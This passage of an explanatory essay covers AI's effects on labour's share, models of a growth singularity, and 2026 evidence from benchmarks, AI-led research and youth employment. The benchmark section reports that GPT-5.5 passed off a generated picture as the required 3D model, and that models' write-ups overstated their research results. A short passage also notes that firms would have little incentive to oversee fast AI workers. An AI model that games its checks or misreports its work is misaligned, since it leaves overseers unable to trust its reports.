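Imas accepts that if new machine-made products arrive fast enough, labour's share will go to zero, and Trammell accepts that the outcome could go either way. They disagree mainly about what today's spending shows. Imas suggests looking at billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell replies in a comment on Imas's essay that billionaires can choose only among today's products. He compares Imas's approach to using the budget of a rich person in medieval England to guess how an American with $40,000 spends it today.

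Recent evidence favours Trammell. He cites research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of national income still fell as new technology created new uses for capital. Patel pointed out that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier even though the world had far more computing power, so people evidently still want more of what the chips can do.

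But singers are a narrow comparison. Imas also counts teaching, care and hospitality as relational work, and says this broader category employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. Most of those jobs exist at least partly because no machine can do them yet, so the figure doesn't show how many parents or patients would pay extra for a person if a machine could do the work. Imas says economists lack the data to answer this, and proposes asking people what they would pay for the same service with and without a human in each role.

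### What buyers pay when the money is real

In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work if a human made it. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people gave lower ratings to art labelled as AI-made, even when the AI had only assisted a human artist.

Experiments with real payments have found much less willingness to pay extra for human work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the readers that ChatGPT wrote it and let the others believe that Brown did. Halfway through, readers stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, under rules that gave them no reason to lie. Readers who thought the story was AI-written rated it clearly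 lower, especially for authenticity, but the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, which chance could easily explain. Offers barely differed even among the 36.6 percent who said they would pay more for human writing. The experiment could not account for people who would never start an AI-written story, or who buy human writing to be seen buying it.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games in three studies with 1,025 participants. Human designers improved a plain game by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, and could test the game between rounds. A competing AI designed games alone, with one set of instructions and no testing. Buyers then bid up to $1 to play a new game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and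 37 cents for human-designed ones. The AI also beat professionals such as game developers and graphic designers, who had expected their own games to sell for 17 cents more than the AI's.

To test whether buyers cared who designed a game, Conlon and Schwardmann told only some of them whether the designer was a human or an AI. The AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than the humans' when buyers did not know and 6.0 cents more when they did, and the gap between those figures could easily be chance. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money also made no difference. But the human designers had used AI too, so buyers were choosing between some human involvement and none, in a cheap product from a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that the result may not apply to star performers or to producers whom the buyer knows, which would include a child's nanny.

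In Imas's own experiments, also with real money, people preferred human work when the product was exclusive. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. A human-made print was worth 44 percent more to them when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, and an AI-made print was worth 21 percent more. In the discussion with Trammell, Imas said that people valued a unique human print much more than a unique AI print, but that the human print's price fell a lot when there were 500 copies. The premium for human work may therefore be larger when it is done for one customer at a time, as in tailoring, than when it is easy to copy, as with stories and games.

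Exclusivity can also come from sources other than human work. In another experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarász, people offered about twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, could not have it. Trammell notes that natural beaches and historical artefacts are also scarce, and that the rich can compete for status by owning sports teams or rocket companies. Some compete just to have the most wealth, and that competition need not employ anyone once machines can build machines.

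Even buyers who prefer human work may fail to get it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI. The median score was only 60 percent, and people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. In every group, including those most hostile to AI art, at least a third of people chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made. A seller could therefore pass off machine work as human and charge the higher price, unless buyers had a reliable way to check. Checking is easier for a haircut than for a picture, as long as robots don't look like people.

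### When the machine is much better

People who prefer a human worker may still choose a machine if its work is much better. Suppose a patient would pay £50 extra for a human doctor. The doctor keeps the work if the AI's diagnosis is worth £30 more to the patient than the doctor's, but probably loses it if the AI's diagnosis might save the patient's life. In Imas's example, the patient doesn't have to choose, because the machine makes the diagnosis and the doctor delivers it. That works when the human contact can be separated from the part that machines do better. It is harder in therapy, where the conversation is both the treatment and the human contact.

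Trammell adds that human services take up the customer's time. If an evening at the theatre is worth £30 to someone, but the same evening with some future machine-made entertainment is worth £50, that person will not go to the theatre even if the ticket is free. Trammell thinks driverless taxis already show this effect, since passengers who prefer them would not take a ride with a human driver even if it were free. The argument is weaker for friendship, worship or sport, where better technology may not produce a better substitute.

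Tastes could also change between generations. Children who grow up with AI tutors may see no reason to pay for a human one. Imas suggests that evolution could work against this, because people who dislike handing their social lives to machines may be more likely to find partners and have children. But tastes can change within a generation, much faster than natural selection works. Abel and Johnson found no significant difference between age groups in how the AI label affected readers. This is only weak evidence that the preference is stable, because the label hardly changed what readers of any age would pay.

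### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Laws can keep people in jobs regardless of what customers prefer. Imas notes that a lawyer's clients pay partly for someone accountable for the work, and that licensing rules keep people involved even where a machine could do the job. Trammell considers such rules "transitional", along with those that reserve roles such as judge, juror and legislator for humans. Political systems have changed many times, from hunter-gatherer bands to empires, and he expects AI-run systems to displace the others once they are much more efficient.

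This argument is more convincing for licences than for juries and parliaments. A country that lets AI handle house sales makes them cheaper, and its neighbours may copy it. Juries and parliaments exist largely so that people have a say in how others judge and govern them, and an efficient machine does not give them that say. In a democracy, voters or their representatives would also have to agree to give up their power. Still, the law can keep a human role after the human has stopped making the decisions, as when a judge signs whatever the machine has drafted.

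Human oversight of AI, the last item on Korinek's list, has a similar problem. Patel expects AI workers to think thousands of times faster than people and to communicate in forms people cannot read. Having a person check every step would slow the work down, so firms would have a strong incentive to check very little. Roles reserved for humans would probably not employ many people, because a country needs few judges and legislators. A government could reserve millions of other jobs by law, but those jobs would depend on political support rather than on what buyers want.

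### Could relational work employ most people?

Imas answers the objection that few people can be artists by saying that nobody needs to be Picasso. A nurse, a fitness instructor or a childcare worker can also make a customer feel that the service is for them personally. But if every service is one-to-one, each hour someone sells is an hour someone else buys. For half of all adults to do such work for 30 hours a week, the average adult would have to buy 15 hours of personal service a week. Care for children and the very old could account for some of this, but buying that much would still be a huge change in how most people live.

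Performance needs far fewer workers, because one musician can entertain millions. Trammell therefore warns that a few stars could keep labour's share of income from vanishing while typical wages fell to a tiny fraction of the economy. Conlon and Schwardmann add to this concern, because they expect their results to apply more to ordinary creative jobs than to stars. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* raises the separate concern that relational jobs may go to people who already have the right connections.

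The remaining question is who would pay. People who work for each other also buy machine-made goods, so part of their income goes to the owners of machines. Wages last only if the owners spend some of it on human services in turn. Suppose that workers live only on wages and spend a fraction h of them on human services, while owners spend a fraction s of their income on such services. Total wages then settle at the level where

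labour share = s / (1 − h + s)

If workers spend half their wages on each other and owners spend 10 percent of their income on human services, the labour share is about 17 percent. The share falls to about 2 percent if owners spend 1 percent, and to zero if they spend nothing, however much workers would like to buy from each other.

Workers might not spend as much as half their budgets on human services. In Trammell's model, when there are five units of machine-made goods per person, anyone with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys no human services. Owners may not spend much on them either. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Trammell argues that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most and so come to own most of the wealth. Imas replied that few people want wealth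 purely for its own sake, and that the return on saving would fall if people had enough machine-made goods. But he had no answer to the possibility that wealth becomes so concentrated that a few exceptional people decide the outcome. If displaced workers had other income, such as dividends or a public payment, they could buy human services too, and wages would depend less on the tastes of the very rich.

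## Could a singularity and human obsolescence happen separately?

Human work could become dispensable in an economy that grows at an ordinary, steady rate, and growth could explode while people still do most of the work. Economists have modelled both cases, as well as futures with both events or neither. They usually define a singularity as some form of runaway growth, because output is easier to express in an equation than superhuman intelligence or a break in expectations.

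### Two types of growth singularity

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two types of singularity. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a definite date, as in the finite-time equation that von Foerster and Roodman used.

Suppose an economy grows by 5 percent a year, and better technology doubles that rate every 35 years. Growth reaches 10 percent after 35 years, 20 percent after 70 and 40 percent after 105. This is a Type I singularity, since output is finite in every year.

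*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related distinction between "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute, and an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The latter is a much stricter definition than Good's original idea of machines that design better machines.

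### Obsolescence with steady growth

Restrepo's model of full automation shows how labour could become dispensable without a singularity. If compute can at first do exactly as much work as people and then grows by 5 percent a year, labour's share of income falls from 50 percent at the start to 8 percent after 50 years and less than 1 percent after 100. Economic growth starts at 2.5 percent a year and rises towards 5 percent without exceeding it. After a century, output would fall by less than 1 percent if everyone stopped working, yet the economy would never have grown as fast as China's did for several decades.

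The result depends on compute growing at a constant rate. If machines can do all work, they can also build more machines, and growth depends on how quickly they do so. In the simplest model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, growth stays constant if each machine's yearly output stays constant. Suppose a machine's yearly output is worth a fifth of its price, people reinvest 40 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out annually. The number of machines then grows by about 3 percent a year in the long run, and labour's share falls towards zero. If a machine's yearly output were instead worth its full price, and people reinvested only 25 percent of output, growth would be about 20 percent a year.

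Steady, modest growth after full automation is therefore possible, but it requires either that machines stay expensive relative to what they produce or that their owners spend nearly all their income, which are fairly special conditions. Trammell and Korinek regard a dramatic rise in growth as one of the more robust results in the literature.

Scarce land could keep the growth rate constant, though not low. In one version of the model, landowners always receive 5 percent of income, and workers and the owners of machines share the rest. After full automation, an economy that used to grow by 2 percent a year would settle at about 27 percent, and labour's share would still vanish. This growth is exponential, so it is neither Type I nor Type II. But output would double in less than three years, which would surely count as a break in expectations.

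Obsolescence also doesn't require a breakthrough in AI. Trammell and Korinek, building on work by Hanson and others, show that rising wages would eventually make general-purpose machines profitable even if the machines never improved. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs £5 million. Nobody buys one today, because the same money does more good as ordinary equipment for human workers. As the economy grows, each worker gets more equipment, so further equipment adds less and another pair of hands adds more. If a third of income goes to the owners of equipment, the model gives a simple threshold:

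equipment per worker = half the price of a robot

In this example the threshold is £2.5 million of equipment per worker. If equipment per worker starts at £250,000 and grows by 2 percent a year, the economy reaches the threshold after about 116 years. Halving the price of the robot brings the date forward by only 35 years. Once the economy passes the threshold, firms build robots in growing numbers, and labour's share falls to zero.

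The argument requires only that such a machine is possible at some price and that ordinary growth continues for long enough. It is little guide to the coming decades, and a century of further growth is not guaranteed. It also eventually leads back to a singularity, because once machines can replace workers, any further improvement in technology makes the growth rate rise year after year. Obsolescence would then come first and cause the acceleration, the reverse of the usual story.

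### Explosive growth while people still work

If growth explodes before machines do most jobs, the most likely cause is automated research. Research produces information, which AI can supply without a robot. Trammell and Korinek cite a study that ranked 11 groups of jobs by their exposure to language models and put scientists and researchers at the top.

Whether automated research leads to explosive growth depends on two opposing forces. More research speeds up progress, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. A standard equation combines them:

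growth rate of technology = c × R^λ / A^β

R is the amount of research, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When machines do the research, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more machines. R then grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate varies with A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, each advance speeds up the next, and the result is a Type II singularity. If λ is smaller, progress slows unless something else, such as a growing population, adds to research.

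The ratio λ/β determines how much research must increase to keep progress steady each time technology doubles. Automated research doubles along with technology, so growth explodes if less than a doubling is enough. The table uses the estimates that Trammell and Korinek report.

| Field | λ/β | Research needed for steady progress each time technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | 8 times as much |
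| Whole economy, if researchers' average ability had not fallen | about 3/5 | 3.2 times as much |
| AI software | above 1 | less than twice as much |
| Computer chips | about 5 | 1.15 times as much |

The estimate of 1/3 comes from research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, automating research alone would not sustain even exponential growth if the population stayed constant. The second estimate accounts for a fall in researchers' average ability as the field recruited more people. AI could avoid this decline because a laboratory can run many copies of its best system.

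The estimates for chips and software are more favourable to an explosion, but less certain. Chip efficiency has doubled about every 18 months, while the number of people working on chips has grown only a fifth as fast. This comparison leaves out any contribution from ideas in other industries. The computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, which means software efficiency has grown slightly faster than the number of AI researchers. But those researchers also had a growing supply of chips for experiments, so they may have contributed less than this comparison suggests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies compute for experiments and data for training as the inputs whose slow growth could hold back software progress.

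Treating AI researchers as interchangeable creates another problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of compute. Without that distinction, a model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. That seems wrong, because some research tasks need an ability that weaker researchers lack, however many of them there are. Similarly, making an AI system cheaper to copy would not help with tasks it cannot do.

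Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a 50 percent chance that the software feedback loop could keep progress accelerating by itself, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These are rough judgements, but the order makes sense because chip production, though the slowest loop to start, adds physical machines and doesn't rely only on finding new ideas.

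Even without a lasting explosion, automating research could cause a long burst of rapid progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that early 2026 hardware could run 10 million virtual researchers if software matched the brain's efficiency. That is about the number of human researchers in the world. Spending on information equipment is still less than 2 percent of American output, so research could expand greatly before the need for human workers to build chips held it back.

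### A singularity within six years

The best-known recent model of this kind, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), combines research on software, research on chips and the wider economy. It includes two kinds of feedback: progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

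Their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar in output. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, this happens at 13 percent of tasks. The effect grows quickly near that threshold, so automating 8 percent is enough to double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in producing ordinary goods, because returns to chip research have fallen so slowly.

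In this model, a singularity happens without making people obsolete, since output would fall to zero if everybody stopped working. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so each task receives a fixed share of income. If labour starts with 60 percent of income and machines take over 13 percent of human tasks, labour keeps about 52 percent, and pay rises along with output.

The same assumption is the weakest part of the argument. It removes weak links, so an infinite supply of software alone would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, with an elasticity of 0.5, it would raise output by 2 percent. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter and that the six-year figure omits them. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach its singularity.

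They reply that growth can still explode despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This may well be right, but the explosion then depends on machines steadily taking over the tasks that still need people, so it is no longer a good example of growth that leaves human work in place.

Trammell and Korinek describe another way for growth and human work to coexist. Machines might be able to build all machines while people were still essential to producing consumer goods and services. If the stock of machines grew by 30 percent a year and machines accounted for a third of the value of consumer goods, consumption would grow by 10 percent a year. Workers would keep a constant share of what consumers spend. This works only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in producing consumer goods is exactly 1. If it is lower, the need for human work limits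 growth, and if it is higher, labour's share disappears.

### Enhanced people instead of machines

Vinge and Kurzweil described routes to a singularity in which the superhuman minds are partly or wholly human. In his 1993 paper, Vinge called this "intelligence amplification" and thought it might be easier than building an AI, because it starts from minds that already work. His suggestions ranged from better teamwork between people and computers to direct links with the brain. Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers, probably in the 2030s.

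The research equation also applies to these routes. If every improvement in technology makes human researchers proportionally more productive, R rises with A, as it does when machines do the research. Growth then explodes under the same condition, λ > β, even though every researcher is human. Good's feedback loop works too, with each generation of enhanced people designing better enhancements for the next.

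Biological improvement would probably protect the need for human labour best. Brilliant people would remain scarce because nobody can copy them overnight like a program. But this would also slow the loop in which enhanced people develop further enhancements. If an enhancement has to be made before birth, its designers must wait about 25 years for the researchers it produces. Fast AI progress would probably overtake this process.

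Brain implants could work much faster, but they protect workers only if the human part still adds something. Suppose a person with an implant produces 100 units of work a day, and the implant's computer produces 98 without the person. An employer would pay at most 2 units for the human contribution. Something similar happened in chess, where for some years after Deep Blue a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but modern programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. An enhanced person might own the implant and so receive all 100 units, but most of that would be income from owning a machine.

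### Jones and Tonetti's delayed acceleration

The argument that neither event will happen in the next few decades rests mainly on weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research produces ideas that improve machines, and machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. The extra output then funds more research. This loop, which they call a flywheel, runs slowly because the tasks still done by people are weak links. Those tasks improve only as fast as people do, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

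They simulate two speeds of automation. In the slow case, machines improve as they have across American private business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040.

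Those figures are from March 2026, and Jones gave somewhat higher ones in a talk in May. In his slow case, growth rises slowly from 2.0 to 3.0 percent. In the fast case, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", it starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 13 percent by 2040. The projected gain in income by 2060 had earlier fallen, from 19 percent in Jones and Tonetti's January draft to 13 percent in March.

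What happens in the long run depends on whether the last human tasks ever disappear. The March version considers three possibilities:

| Tasks that always need people | Labour share | Growth in the slow case | Growth in the fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls to zero | Eventually explodes | Income infinite before 2060 |
| A fraction that shrinks towards zero | Stays near 64% | Rises slowly towards 19% a year | Income infinite before 2060 |
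| 3% | Rises to 100% | Eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |

The model therefore covers three of the four combinations. In the first row, a singularity and obsolescence happen together. In the second row of the fast case, income becomes infinite while workers still receive almost two-thirds of it, because the few tasks left to humans become so valuable. Only the bottom row rules out both events permanently, but even there, automating the other 97 percent of tasks makes people much richer before growth slows.

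The slow case is very close to the border between steady and explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the flywheel in one number, Φ (phi). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, and otherwise settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

Φ is 0.95 in the slow case and about 2.06 in the fast one. With population growth of 1 percent, a Φ of 0.95 gives growth of 19 percent a year, while 0.90 would give 9 percent. In the approximate formula, raising the elasticity of substitution from 0.3 to 0.5 while holding the other inputs fixed lifts Φ in the slow case to about 1.3. Modest measurement errors could therefore change the long-run forecast from steady growth to an explosion. They have less effect on the forecast for the next few decades, because weak links slow the whole transition. In the fast case, the simple finite-time equation would put the singularity about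 23 years after the simulation's 2020 start, whereas the full model takes nearly 40.

The historical data are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the American private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. If so, automation has driven most of that sector's growth for 70 years without making workers obsolete. But if the rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

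### Objections to the slow forecast

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* argues that the model contains nothing specific to AI. Because it treats all ideas alike, the model cannot show what would happen if AI first improved itself and then improved everything else. The post also suggests adding digital workers, whose number depends on investment and who could take over the role of slow-growing human labour in the model.

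The post also objects to Jones and Tonetti's reliance on past data. They assume that extra research will speed up progress in the same way as before, and that ideas will get harder to find at the same rate. AI might change both by searching old work better and choosing more promising experiments. That is plausible, but the post offers only anecdotes as evidence and acknowledges that "it takes a model to beat a model".

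Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement to robots. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that might need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. Weak links such as the energy supply would remain after that, but most would not be human. If so, a low elasticity would slow growth without preserving the need for workers.

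This is a better objection than claiming that weak links don't exist. The prediction about robots has less support because it assumes that rapid progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work. Bayesian Investor argues that robots can now learn well enough and mainly need more data, compute and ordinary engineering. Even if that is true, factories would have to build hundreds of millions of robots to replace most manual workers.

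### Limits on running research in parallel

A singularity might also fail to arrive because millions of AI researchers could not all do useful work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that duplicating work is less useful in research than in production. A second identical factory doubles the number of cars made, but a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing.

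Standard models assume that technology can advance at any speed given enough researchers. Trammell gives the counterexample of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. However many engineers join the team, they still have to identify, install and test improvements, usually several times over. AI research has similar delays because some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs but do not make each run shorter.

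Better tools can raise the limit. A good simulator would let the factory test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more compute. If these tools improve as quickly as the research workforce grows, an explosion happens as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may be delayed. If they improve too slowly, research gets faster but does not keep accelerating. A high λ/β is therefore not enough to show that an explosion will follow.

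Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI systems doing research can share code and results instantly, and they may become cleverer as well as more numerous. But copies of one system tend to have the same blind spots. He says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

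Competition could also limit growth. A company invests in a new product because it expects to profit before a rival makes something better. If automated research made every product obsolete within weeks, few companies would recover their costs, so they would invest less. Trammell and Korinek mention a model in which automating one stage of research reduces growth for this reason. But governments could pay for the research, and one large AI company might gain enough from its own improvements to keep investing.

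These limits would do little to protect jobs. A shortage of new ideas doesn't stop a firm from buying another copy of a machine that can already do the work. If AI learned to do every existing job before research hit such a limit, people could become dispensable without a Type II singularity.

### When one event leads to the other

Although the two events can happen separately, each makes the other more likely. Once machines do all production, growth no longer depends on a larger human workforce. In Trammell and Korinek's model, even technology that improves at a constant rate is then enough to cause a Type I singularity, as long as land and other resources do not limit output. More machines produce more output, and as the machines improve, their number grows faster.

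Automating production also makes a Type II singularity easier to reach. The requirement that λ/β exceed 1 applies while people keep their present role in production. As machines take over more of it, extra technology raises output more, which pays for more research. If machines do all research and λ/β is 1/3, Trammell and Korinek's equations imply that growth becomes explosive once labour's share of income falls to between a fifth and a third, depending on how one measures technology. If machines do all research and production, even a very low ratio is enough in the model. The pessimistic economy-wide estimate is therefore much weaker evidence against such a singularity if machines replace production workers as well as scientists.

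The link from a singularity to obsolescence is less direct. Faster research would not by itself replace a plumber, but it could produce a cheap robot plumber much sooner. Trammell and Korinek suggest that an otherwise temporary surge in progress could become permanent by bringing forward the machines that automate everything else. People would remain essential only if some of their tasks could not be automated even with an enormous research effort, or if buyers insisted on a human.

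The order of events would matter a lot to workers. If research accelerated first, pay in the remaining jobs could rise quickly for years, because that work would be the bottleneck in a much richer economy. If cheap general-purpose machines came first, wages could fall before faster growth had made most goods cheaper.

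## What do the data and forecasts show so far?

If an intelligence explosion were under way, AI systems would be doing a growing share of the research that improves them, and economic growth would eventually rise. If most people were becoming obsolete, machines would be able to do whole jobs, employers would need fewer people, and in most models workers' share of national income would fall. These signs need not appear together. In the weak-link model described earlier, labour keeps almost all income until machines can do about nine-tenths of tasks, so machines should become much more capable long before workers' share of income falls much.

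The evidence through late 2026 roughly fits that order. AI systems have become far more capable within a year, while most economic statistics have changed little.

### Whole projects: from 2.5 to 41 percent in about a year

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole jobs than most benchmarks because it uses real freelance assignments, such as drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. Its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, averaging about 25 hours and $580 each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

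When the index came out in late 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for the model released in November. The next best model in Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3 percent, so about half of the year's gain came with a single release.

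A machine that can do a project may still cost more than a person. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If the model had used the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $580 for a professional. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the same budget would mean about $360 per acceptable result. The client would also have to check which results were acceptable.

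Checking AI's work is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on earlier models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent when human evaluators had found 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, not from the crude, untextured 3D model it was supposed to show. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice. For now, this supports Narayanan's expectation that people will move from building things to evaluating them.

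The index leaves out most of the work around a project. For the advertisement, the client had already decided what to advertise, written a brief and recorded the voiceover. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index and two similar tests for Epoch AI. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but conclude that even high scores would not mean AI could automate digital professions from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

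Their conclusion also covers GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional digital work. The latest result comes from an internal successor, GDPval v2, which uses longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without a starting score, this gain shows that the models are getting better at such projects, but not how many they can finish to a professional standard.

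### What a time horizon measures

For software work, the best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given probability. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should have an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent usually finishes much sooner.

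The longest time horizon among leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a roughly thousandfold increase in six years, according to METR (2026). The test can no longer reliably measure the best models, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Task lengths are also least certain for the longest tasks. In January 2026 the set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

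GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of success on tasks that take people about that long. But its results varied widely from task to task. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As in Narayanan's example, an employer could safely hand over only the tasks at which it always succeeded.

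METR explains why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The people it timed were like new hires who knew little about the project, and someone familiar with the work would usually be faster. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Real jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Horizons of months or years would be even harder to interpret, because most human projects of that length need collaboration (METR, 2026), while every task in METR's set is self-contained.

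Time horizons also don't predict how well models do on the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. In July 2026, models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. How long a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to which jobs will last.

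None of these tests covers physical work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6 percent for its predecessor. That is fast progress, though a simulated room is easier to work in than a real building site. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, business school professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI. His definition covers only intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he notes that it excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

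### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If this 26 percent took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could complete about 1.35 times as much research (1 / 0.74). This is a large gain for six months, but the remaining 74 percent still limits the total. The real gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

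In October 2026, Epoch AI tested one of the harder parts of research by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results do not show whether they could have invented it.

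The two findings are compatible. A laboratory can give AI much of its coding, testing and analysis while people still supply the main ideas, and a shortage of ideas would then limit the feedback loop. But Epoch AI's test covered only one invention, and by November Fable 5 was two versions behind. Its successor scored more than twice as high on freelance projects. Anthropic's figures are clear evidence that AI has started to contribute to its own improvement, while Epoch AI's result suggests that in mid-2026 it could not yet do the work alone.

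### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

If AI were making workers unnecessary, employment should fall first in occupations where AI can do most of the work. Economists rank occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much AI could affect their tasks. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

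The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) applies the same approach to payroll records from 25,000 American firms. These firms employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The table shows how fast employment has changed each year since then.

| Workers | Least exposed fifth of occupations | Most exposed fifth of occupations |
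|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

By April 2026, the difference between the two figures for young workers had added up to a gap of about 18 percent, close to the result in the August paper. Employment of young software developers and customer service workers fell substantially, while employment of young home health aides grew.

The gap is too small to affect national employment much. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample, and the most exposed occupations made up 38 percent of jobs. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, a 19 percent shortfall among those in the most exposed occupations would be about 0.5 percent of all employment.

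It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. Three findings support AI as a cause. Young workers' employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where people delegate whole tasks to AI, but showed no such pattern in occupations where people work alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap remained after they accounted for interest rates and remote work and excluded the technology industry. Another American study found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not.

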